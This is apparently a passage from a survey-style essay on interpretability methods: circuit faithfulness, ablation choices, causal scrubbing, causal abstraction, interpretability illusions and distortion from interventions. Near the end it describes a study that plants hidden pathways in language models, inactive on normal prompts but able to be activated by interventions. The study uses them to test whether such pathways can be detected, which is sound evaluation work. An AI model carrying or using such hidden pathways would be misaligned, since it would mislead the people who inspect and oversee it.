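A defender might reply that the privileged domain is everything the model can receive as input. This appears to settle the dispute for X-Proportion. All strings of the same length send the same positions along the disputed edge, so the edge stays out of the circuit however many strings Z contains. But Conmy and colleagues' corrupted inputs had scrambled position encodings, which would put the edge back in the circuit. "Every possible input" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies whether positions are part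 of the input or part of the model.

### Whether the widest domain returns the whole network

Very wide domains also bring components into the circuit because of what they do outside the task. Suppose a model's output is A + B. On the task, A is +3 or −3 and gives the right answer, while B is always 0. On French text, B is 10. If the domain Z contains only task inputs, A alone is a robust circuit. If Z also contains French text, an ablation can set B to 10, so the circuit must include B even though B contributes nothing on the task.

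One could argue that B belongs in the circuit because the model would fail if B became active at the wrong time, so B's inactivity is part of how the network does the task. By this reasoning, the circuit for any task would include most of the network, because almost every head and MLP in a language model strongly affects the output on some text. Circuits for different tasks would then be much the same. If the experimenter could insert arbitrary numbers, including ones that no input produces, the circuit would have to contain almost everything that can influence the output.

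The experiments on image models do not reach this extreme because even their widest neighbourhoods are small. At the widest setting, the certified circuit kept 23 of 34 neurons for MNIST and 7 of 8 filters for TaxiNet. The CIFAR-10 circuits kept 66 of 72 filters, but so did the circuits found with zero ablation, so the strict tolerance of 0.1 is a more likely reason for their size than the domain.

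Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, looked for circuits in a modified language model the size of GPT-2 that would choose the right closing bracket on every prompt when all other edges were set to zero. One circuit was wrong on 9 of 256 new prompts, and a later one on 1 of 256. The first circuit to get all 512 prompts right in a further test had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads. Somani varied the prompts but not the values that replaced the ablated edges, so this is only indirect evidence. It suggests that ruling out every exception takes many attention heads, though 340 edges are still a small part of such a graph.

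### Whether verification reaches language models

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifying transformers is still a major challenge. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both verification and methods that prove bounds on a model's accuracy currently work only on small models, and neither provides a unique correct circuit.

Somani explains that one obstacle is attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and so produces formulas that solvers cannot handle at the width of GPT-2. He therefore changed the model. He removed its normalisation layers, replaced two attention heads with short programs that pick out tokens by identity and position, and adjusted only those two heads' own weights. One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary, which left a three-edge circuit for closing quotation marks that he could verify on 1,280 prompts in 67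 seconds. The proof applies to the rebuilt model and does not show how the original closes its quotes. It also assumes zero ablation, and Somani lists the ablation and the domain as parts of the claim.

Language may not require a verifier, however, if the domain is a finite list of prompts. Using each of 1,280 prompts as a donor for every other would take about 1.6 million runs, fewer than the two million pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested for each circuit. Because this test would try every case, it would prove patching robustness over the listed prompts. It would not extend to all possible texts, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences alone.

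A continuous domain would cover infinitely many inputs at once, but text has no obvious counterpart to a slightly altered photograph. One could let the token embeddings vary within small ranges, as one does with pixel values, but most of the resulting inputs would not correspond to any text.

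## The view that the explanation itself fixes the interventions

The definitions so far treat a circuit as a set of components, which leaves the question of what should replace the rest of the model. Other researchers think a set of components is the wrong thing to test, because a list of heads does not yet explain anything. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, point out that ablations suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes. A full explanation contains both kinds of claim, and the second kind implies which replacements should leave the behaviour unchanged, so the experimenter can derive the test from the explanation. For example, if a head contributes only a signal that some name has occurred before, its output on one prompt should work equally well on any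 other prompt with a repeated name.

### Deriving the swaps from a hypothesis

Chan and colleagues worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The main account of their method, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), defines a hypothesis as three things:

- a graph G of the network's computation, including the loss function
- a smaller graph I, the interpretation, whose nodes compute quantities that a person can understand
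- a mapping c from each node of I to a node of G

Nodes of G with no counterpart in I are unimportant under the hypothesis. The mapping only pairs up nodes and does not translate activations into meanings. Two inputs count as equivalent for a node of G if its counterpart in I has the same value on both.

In Redwood Research's example, the input is a list of three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. D also receives the output of a component C. Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7). The first number in (8, 0, 4) is also greater than 3, so A's activation on that input can replace its activation on the original. C's output does not matter under the hypothesis, so its activation can come from any input.

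Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in one run:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. Starting from the output, look at every component that feeds into it.
3. If a component has a counterpart in I, draw a new input on which the counterpart has the same value. Use that input as the reference for this component, and repeat the procedure for everything that feeds into it.
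4. If a component has no counterpart, use its activation on a randomly drawn input.

In the example, D's counterpart is true for (5, 6, 7), so the procedure might switch to (2, 9, 1), for which it is also true. It then gives A an input whose first number is at most 3, such as (1, 8, 8), and B an input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (0, 4, 6). A and B now give different answers, although they agreed on the original input, but if the hypothesis is right, D's output still means the same thing.

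The average loss over many such runs gives a score:

loss recovered = 100 × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the intact model's loss, and L_random is its loss after the experimenter has shuffled the correct answers. A perfect hypothesis recovers 100%.

The method uses resampling throughout because, according to Redwood Research, people who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activations carry no relevant information about the particular input. They rarely mean that the network ignores those activations altogether, since replacing them with enormous numbers would usually ruin the output. Substituting an activation from a random input removes only the connection to this input, whereas substituting zero or the mean also removes the normal variation.

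In this scheme, a circuit alone is a very weak hypothesis because it doesn't specify what the components compute. If the interpretation merely copies the circuit, so that inputs are equivalent only when they give a component identical activations, almost nothing inside the circuit can be swapped. The test is then roughly ordinary resample ablation of everything outside the circuit. A hypothesis about what the components compute allows more swaps, so it is more likely to fail.

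### A parenthesis checker

Redwood Research tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and at no point do the closing ones outnumber the opening ones. The researchers had already studied the model by other means and tested three claims about it:

1. Two heads check that the string begins with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds. A third head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
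2. The first two heads rely on an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses, and on the first character.
3. The third head combines separate checks of the depth at every position.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because each added claim permits more swaps. With all three claims, a single run can combine activations from 51 different inputs. The researchers concluded that their explanation was incomplete because it either left out some routes through the network or described some features imprecisely.

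The 72% figure is hard to judge. The intact model had a loss of 0.0003, shuffling the answers raised it to 4.30, and scrubbing with all three claims gave 1.22. But only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57, which is lower than the scrubbed model's. The researchers replied that the scrubbed model is very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss, and that rescaling its outputs would probably bring its loss well below that of a constant guess.

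A description can also score high despite containing an error. In an earlier version of claim 1, the first two heads only compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. This version recovered 88%, and the score rose to 93% when the researchers added the check on the first character. They could not have inferred from the 88% alone that this check was missing.

A simple explanation of induction did worse under this method. In induction, a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the loss. It recovered 86% after the researchers added several more routes for information.

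A few months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He suggested judging explanations by their uses, such as helping someone construct inputs that fool the model. He later said that loss recovered was the most reasonable measure available, but doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model.

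### False hypotheses that pass

The forum post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. In one experiment, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and 24 hypotheses covered every possible order. The method worked well here because the loss after scrubbing was higher the further a hypothesis departed from the true order.

Other false hypotheses got perfect scores. Suppose the task is to say whether two random bits differ, but the program just outputs the first bit, which is right half the time. A researcher proposes that it outputs the second bit. Under this hypothesis, the experimenter may swap the first bit freely, which makes the program's output random. The swaps correct as many answers as they spoil, so the average loss stays at 0.5 and the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

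The same cancellation can occur in a program that does better than chance. One program in the post added up a list of numbers but always gave a total 2 too high. The last number was +1 or −1 at random, and the false hypothesis was that this number did not matter. Swapping it changed the error to 0 in a quarter of cases and to 4 in another quarter, and left it at 2 in the rest, so the average error was still 2.

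These failures come from using average loss as the score. In the example with two bits, the scrubbed program gives the same output as the intact one only half the time, so a measure that compares outputs directly would reject the hypothesis. One defence of average loss, made in the comments on the post, is that a researcher may only want to know why a model does well on average. An explanation of that need not reproduce random noise in the model's answers. The hypothesis about the mechanism therefore does not determine the measure of success, which the researcher still has to choose.

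Redwood Research had itself described a similar problem with IOI. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, perhaps because they counteract the name movers on other kinds of text. On IOI prompts they only reduce performance, so a hypothesis that omits them may appear to explain the whole performance while missing part of the mechanism.

A hypothesis may also not specify which activations should come from the same donor. In the standard version of causal scrubbing, all the unimportant inputs to one component come from one donor, and different components have different donors. Without a rule like this, the result would depend on whether the researcher had drawn a layer as one node or as several. In tests of the parenthesis checker, for example, the score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers drew separate donors for several signals that had previously come from the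 same string, although the hypothesis had become more specific. They did not regard this as a real improvement, because mixing the donors had diluted signals that the hypothesis failed to explain.

One proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the most damaging set of swaps that the hypothesis allows. This is like requiring a circuit to remain faithful under every admissible ablation, except that the explanation determines which ablations are admissible. Doing so would expose the cancellation in the examples above, though a commenter expected the worst case to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

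No choice of swaps can make up for a lack of variety in the dataset. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together, and it cannot test a swap if no other input has the required property. For example, if the X-Proportion strings all had the same length, an interpretation would recover the full loss whether or not it included the attention head's use of positions. Researchers can include that use in the hypothesis before any test, but they need donors with different positions to confirm it.

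### Interventions that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. A related approach also makes swaps that should change the behaviour, and checks that it changes as predicted. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theory of this approach. The researcher proposes an algorithm, called the high-level model, and an alignment that assigns each of the algorithm's variables to part of the network. The algorithm explains the network if the two respond in the same way to corresponding interventions.

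Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. The experimenter performs an intervention i on L and the corresponding intervention ω(i) on H, and τ translates L's state into H's variables. For every i in a chosen set, translating L's state after i must give H's state after ω(i).

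Their example is a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In a small hand-built network for this task, the first hidden layer has two units for each pair. Both are zero if the pair matches, and exactly one is positive if it does not. So the researcher aligns the algorithm's variable for each pair with those two units.

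The main test is an interchange intervention, which sets part of the network to the value it takes on another input. With binary inputs, it could go as follows:

| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1, 1 (match) | 0, 1 (no match) | no |
| Donor input | 0, 1 (no match) | 0, 0 (match) | no |
| Original, with the first result from the donor | no match | no match | yes |

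The experimenter changes the first result in the algorithm and the two aligned units in the network. The algorithm and the network then both output "yes", which neither input produces on its own, so the network cannot have passed by copying the donor's answer, as the IOI circuit seemed to do when it completed a sentence with "them". Li and Janson try to avoid spoofing, but here it is deliberate because the algorithm predicts its effect.

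The researcher also states the task in the algorithm, before choosing any donor. For IOI, the algorithm might find the repeated name and output the other one. A researcher who thinks the circuit must also decide that a name comes next would add a variable for this decision. Miller and colleagues would instead settle whether this decision is part of the task by choosing between zero and mean ablation. Testing the extra variable still depends on suitable donors.

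Geiger and colleagues present circuit analysis and causal scrubbing as special cases of the theory. They classify ablation as abstraction by a three-variable model in which two variables cause the third. For a circuit test, the two causes can be the prompt and a switch for whether the complement has its normal activations, and the effect is the output. The circuit is faithful if the switch makes no difference to the output. This model has no variables for repeated names or copying, so it does not describe how the circuit works. It also does not specify which values the complement takes when the switch is off, so the faithfulness of a bare circuit still depends on the ablation.

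Networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so the theory also allows degrees of faithfulness. A common measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If a network errs on one pair of objects, a more complicated algorithm with the same error built in fits it exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that, strictly speaking, the network implements the complicated algorithm. They suggest that the simple one may still explain more, for example because simpler algorithms are more useful for prediction. That reason for preferring the simple algorithm does not come from the interventions themselves.

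### A choice in practice

Gao and colleagues validated their circuits with mean ablation, even though their weight-sparse models offer unusually good conditions for testing full explanations. Each circuit kept its performance when they ablated the rest of the model, and the model did badly when they ablated only the circuit. They then spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits and checked their descriptions of individual components by patching.

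One of these circuits determines whether a list in a Python program needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, which gives a rough measure of nesting depth. A second head compares this measure with a threshold to produce a yes-or-no answer.

Causal scrubbing would be a harder test for this circuit to pass. If the hypothesis is that the first head's output represents nesting depth, the experimenter may swap that output between any two programs with the same depth. But the output is an average, which shrinks as a list gets longer, so the value from a long nested list may fall below the threshold when inserted into a short one. The circuit could therefore fail even though it contains all the right components, because "nesting depth" describes the signal only approximately. A more exact description would be the number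 of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. But few programs in a dataset have exactly the same value of this fraction, and standard causal scrubbing does not swap values that are merely close.

Mean ablation avoids this difficulty because it tests only whether the listed components are enough when the others are held at their averages, not whether the description of what those components compute is correct.

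Gao and colleagues also tested the description in another way. If the model averages over the text so far, a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model forget the second bracket. They found that this happened in both the intact sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability. "Causal Scrubbing" recommended this kind of practical success as a standard. The test requires no replacement values, because the experimenter only runs the intact model on new prompts, but it checks one consequence of the explanation and does not show that the circuit is complete.

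### Alignments that are too flexible

In causal abstraction, the researcher also has to choose an alignment between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss structure that exists. An algorithm's variables often do not correspond to separate groups of neurons. For the task with two pairs, researchers had earlier found no such correspondence in a trained network, but they found a good match after rotating a layer's activation space. Researchers therefore use distributed alignment search, which learns a suitable rotation by gradient descent.

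Rotation is one of many ways to redescribe a network, and some of them stretch the idea of implementation. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same task. One variable records whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects, but none records whether the second pair matches. One can work that out from the other two variables, so after a change of variables the circuit counts as implementing the original algorithm. To intervene on the missing variable, the experimenter has to change how the circuit computes its answer, not just set an activation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable.

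Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed what happens when the alignment can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
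- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If a layer still contains the whole input, a sufficiently flexible alignment can recover that input. If each output has some activation pattern that produces it, the alignment can find the pattern for the output the algorithm requires. The alignment can therefore implement the algorithm itself, whatever the network was computing.

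Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They used an algorithm for IOI whose one internal variable records which of the two names is repeated. With a flexible alignment, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The algorithm could also match trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned IOI. In small networks for the task with two pairs, the apparent location of the computation depended on the kind of alignment. Alignments restricted to rotations matched the early layers much better than the last one, but flexible alignments matched every layer almost perfectly.

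Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an older version of this problem in philosophy. They argued that, on simple accounts of computation, almost any physical object implements almost any program, given a suitable mapping between their states. Many philosophers responded by adding conditions, including some on causal structure. Sutter and colleagues showed that causal conditions are not enough if the mapping remains unrestricted.

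One reply is to allow only linear alignments, such as rotations. In a 410-million-parameter model that began to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps, a flexible alignment gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, while the accuracy of linear alignments rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but said they could not formally justify preferring linear alignments. There is also growing evidence that some networks represent some information nonlinearly, and a linear alignment could miss it.

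Another reply is to require that an alignment work on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise recommend connecting the choice of alignments to generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible alignment had low accuracy on names absent from its training data, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. The theorem guarantees only that a matching alignment exists, so one learned from limited data may not generalise. But the flexible alignments did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the researcher has to decide how different the new inputs should be. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) considers the strictest answer, that an abstraction should hold in every possible environment, and finds that learning such an abstraction is computationally infeasible.

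Linear alignments can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" for singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. An alignment can then use a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb.

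For example, suppose the extra neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the verb signal is −0.5 for both, which produces "is". Replacing a "man" sentence's component along the halfway direction with that of a "woman" sentence adds 1 to both the neuron and the verb signal. The verb signal becomes +0.5, so the model produces "are". The intervention makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although it doesn't in the intact model.

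Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found features of this kind in trained models, in tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, because the intervention can join two signals that operate independently when the model runs normally.

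## The view that ablation distorts a mechanism that exists without it

The complaint about parasite features assumes there is a fact about how the intact model works. An intervention can misleadingly join two signals only if the model keeps them apart when it runs normally. On this realist view, a network computes each answer in some definite way, and ablation is an imperfect instrument for finding out how. If two ablations disagree about a circuit, there is still, to a realist, a definite mechanism, just as there is still a definite temperature when two thermometers disagree. A realist can also accept that several circuits may pass the same test, as Bayat Makou and colleagues stress, because a circuit can pass without being the mechanism.

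Miller and colleagues describe the purpose of ablation as "deleting" particular causal pathways. Realists cite as evidence the fact that ablation also changes how the rest of the network behaves.

### Components that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's output added to the logit of the model's top answer during a normal run, which they could do without ablating anything because the residual stream is a sum. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the layer's contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the contribution and may disrupt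 later layers too.

Later layers were making up for the loss. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally push the top answer's logit down did so less. When a middle layer was ablated, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A toy model shows how a backup can completely hide a component's contribution from ablation. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The backup f outputs 0 when x equals u, and outputs u otherwise. With u = 3, the intact model computes 3 + 0. With x set to zero, it computes 0 + 3. Ablating x therefore doesn't change the output, even though x supplied all of it in the normal run.

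The backup heads in the IOI circuit behave similarly. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small learned to keep such backups because of dropout, but the model in *The Hydra Effect* compensated even though it was trained without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for the output in such cases, the one that normally has the effect or the one that takes over after the ablation. The realist says it is the one that normally has the effect. An ablation test could easily support the other answer. Suppose someone proposes an IOI circuit that contains the backup heads but leaves out the regular name movers. Ablating the name movers might activate the backups and give the circuit a good score.

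### Pathways that open only under intervention

Compensation makes an important component look unimportant, but the opposite error is also possible. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can make a signal appear to control the output through a route the model never uses. This can happen when patching along a direction in activation space, as distributed alignment search does, if that direction mixes one that varies with the input but has no effect on the output with another that could affect the output but stays the same on every input.

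Their toy network copies its input x to the output through three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. Unit 1 has no influence, unit 2 is always zero, and unit 3 carries the signal. Here are two ways to patch a run on the input 1 with activations from the input 5:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
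| Input 5 (donor) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch the sum of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch raises the sum of the first two units from 1 to 5 but leaves their difference at 1, so unit 2 becomes 2. The output changes exactly as it would if the patched sum carried the signal, even though unit 3 still holds the old value.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and also report it in real models. In GPT-2 small, they found a direction in an MLP's activations that seemed to encode which name comes first in an IOI sentence, although that MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

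Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They also examine the test that Makelov and colleagues used, which removes from a direction whatever the next weights ignore and checks whether the patch still works. When Wu and colleagues applied this test to unit 3, the output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test rejects the direction that everyone agrees is right. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which is slightly better. Wu and colleagues note that the original code also rescales the remaining part to unit length, which they expected to make the problem worse. With rescaling, both patches give 5, so neither version of the test singles out unit 3.

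Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is more damaging. In the MLPs, patching switched the model's answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% when Wu and colleagues patched the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the fall in logit difference, which can be large without changing any answers. For factual recall, they had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction might only return the donor's answer.

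The most serious point for a realist is that the toy network has another correct description. Twice unit 2 equals the sum of units 1 and 2 minus their difference. The output is therefore

unit 3 + (sum of units 1 and 2) − (difference of units 1 and 2)

which on a normal run is x + x − x. Described this way, the network copies its input by two routes and cancels one of them, and the patch changes a signal that was there all along. Makelov and colleagues recognise this description but think it implausible that most MLPs contain such perfectly cancelling pairs. That is a reasonable judgement about which description is better. But the two descriptions agree about every activation and every output, so the normal run alone does not choose between them. A realist also needs some reason to prefer individual units to sums and differences of units.

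### Activations outside the normal range

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that interventions commonly produce activations unlike any in a normal run. All three popular methods they examined, including distributed alignment search, moved activations away from their natural distribution. Checking for such activations may therefore not be enough to identify misleading interventions. Geometry partly explains why they are common. If a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc.

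But unusual activations are not always misleading. Grant and colleagues call a divergence from normal activations harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in ways the experimenter doesn't notice. They add that the harm depends on what the experimenter is claiming. An intervention that works through an abnormal pathway can still show that someone could control the model that way.

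In the toy network, both patches produce states that no input produces, since units 1 and 3 always match in a normal run. The correct patch, on unit 3, produces a state 2.83 from the nearest normal state, compared with 2.45 for the misleading patch. Judging the patches by distance would therefore cast more doubt on the correct one.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same thing on a much larger scale. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

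On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest normal activations was worse than chance at identifying successes that came through a planted pathway. Distributed alignment search tended to select these pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the altered models, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task came mainly through the planted pathways, except in models where they had made the pathways especially hard to detect.

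Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They forced each neuron there back into the range it occupies on normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

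In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This result favors patching, but the check for such neurons caught no more than 2.6% of the successes that came through abnormal combinations, compared with 80% to 94% of those that came through detectable planted pathways. The interventions also changed the residual stream at only one position in one layer, whereas a circuit test may replace thousands of signals at once.

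A better control is to compare interventions that disturb the network equally. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patching one token position in Gemma 3 recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position recovered none. The activations moved about equally far from normal in both cases, so general disruption cannot explain the difference, although a hidden pathway at the first position still could.

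### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that distortion affects faithfulness scores. They call the change that ablation makes to a circuit's inputs "context distortion". They suspected that a circuit might score well because it happens to work with the replacement signals, while a better circuit might score badly because it does not work with them.

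To test this, they compared pairs of circuits of equal size using two measures:

- F, the faithfulness score, is the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output and the intact model's, averaged over 100 prompts.
- Q, the behavioural standard, is how often the circuit gives the intact model's answer on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, it is how often the circuit names a later year.

A misranking occurs when F and Q rank two circuits in opposite orders. Geng and colleagues varied the ablation used for F but always computed Q by resampling, with three donors for each prompt.

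They used four tasks in pretrained models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring, and Acronym, in which GPT-2 small completes a three-letter abbreviation. Ten more tasks came from InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. For each task, they made new circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the known or published circuit with components from outside it. Because no search algorithm chose these circuits, any misranking had to come from the evaluation. They then repeated the comparison with 1,680 circuits from four search methods: ACDC, a version of subnetwork probing that selects edges (Edge-SP), and two methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients (EAP and EAP-IG).

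The table gives the percentage of pairs misranked in the pretrained models.

| Circuits compared | F by resampling | F by means | F by zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Edited, Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Edited, Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Found by EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
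| Found by ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Geng and colleagues emphasise the reversals in the resampling column (13.2% to 24.4%) because they occur even with activations from real prompts. But F and Q use the same kind of ablation there, so whatever distortion resampling causes affects both. F and Q also differ in their prompts and in what they measure. Unlike KL divergence, Q depends only on the chosen answer, which can flip after a tiny change if two answers were nearly tied. Geng and colleagues mention this possibility.

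Most of these reversals are also small. Among the circuits that the search methods found, the median gap in Q was 0.67 percentage points. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts and three donors give 300 answers, so that gap amounts to two answers. Only 36 of the 959 reversals involved a gap of five points or more. Another hundred prompts could easily reverse the order of many of these pairs.

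### The ablation inside the standard

The rest of the table looks like stronger evidence of distortion. On Greater-Than, the gaps are too large for chance to explain: replacing resampling with zeros raises the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuits that F wrongly prefers are worse by 25.5 points on average.

But Q is computed with resampling, so the 53.4% shows that zero ablation and resampling often disagree about which Greater-Than circuit is better, as Miller and colleagues would expect. If Geng and colleagues had computed Q with zero ablation, they might have found that resampling misranks circuits. To show that zero ablation distorts the mechanism and resampling does not, a realist needs a standard that, unlike Q, doesn't depend on ablation.

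Geng and colleagues defend Q by showing that it falls when they damage a circuit believed to be right. The published IOI circuit gives the model's answer 99% of the time, and swapping out 75% of its edges lowers the average to 48%. This shows that Q responds to something important, but a score based on means might well fall too, so the test doesn't establish that Q is neutral between ablations.

InterpBench offers a better test because the right circuit is known in advance. On one of its tasks, zero ablation ranked an edited circuit above the known one in 129 of 180 comparisons. Resampling did so in two and mean ablation in none. The realist can therefore say, without relying on Q, that zero ablation gave the wrong answer.

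Even so, the result depends on what "known" means. InterpBench trained its models by swapping activations between inputs. Swaps inside the planned circuit had to change the output as the algorithm predicted, and swaps elsewhere had to leave it unchanged. This training ensures that the other components carry no information about the input that affects the output, but the circuit can still rely on their constant outputs, which zero ablation removes. The circuit is therefore known in the sense that suits resampling, and someone who wants circuits to run on their own could reply that it is incomplete.

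### Restoring part of the normal context

Geng and colleagues also tested distortion more directly. They selected 100 pairs of circuits found by the search methods. F had misranked each pair on both sets of prompts, and the two circuits differed in Q by at least half a point. Without changing the circuits, they restored some of the excluded connections to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. For each pair they tried up to 50 sets of connections, ten at each of five sizes. They counted a repair only if the same set of connections made F rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts.

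This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred under resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups into which Geng and colleagues had divided the connections. Typically, these groups were the inputs to a single component and contained 17 connections in total.

The experiment shows that the preference between two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside both. It less clearly shows that distortion *caused* the errors, because Geng and colleagues did not try the same procedure on pairs that F had ranked correctly. If restoring a few signals would reverse many of those too, the result would mainly show that the rankings are fragile. They also ran no matched random controls, and with up to 50 attempts, a close pair has many chances to change order. Checking the repairs on separate prompts guards against repairs that work only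 on particular prompts, but not against reversals that come from making many attempts.

Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnostic rather than a new definition of faithfulness, because restoring every excluded signal would make even an empty circuit match the intact model. They warn that restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not compute itself. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism, so a high Q does not prove that the circuit is right. They write that isolating a circuit without distorting its context is still an open problem.

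### Constant signals

Even if someone solved this problem, zero ablation and resampling would still give different answers about whether the circuit in the compiled model X-Proportion includes the edge that carries positions. Resampling leaves the edge out without distorting anything relevant to the attention head, because the head receives the same positions as in a normal run.

A realist could call the zero-ablation result a distortion, because the head never runs without positions. Restoring them would repair the smaller circuit, as Geng and colleagues repaired theirs. Yu and colleagues, who want a circuit to work with everything else set to zero, would say that the repair had put back a missing part. Geng and colleagues propose distinguishing the computation a circuit performs from the supporting context it needs, and testing whether the sources of that context belong in the circuit.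 In X-Proportion, we know without such a test where the positions come from and how the head uses them. We still have to decide whether to count them as computation or as context, but that choice does not change how the intact model runs.

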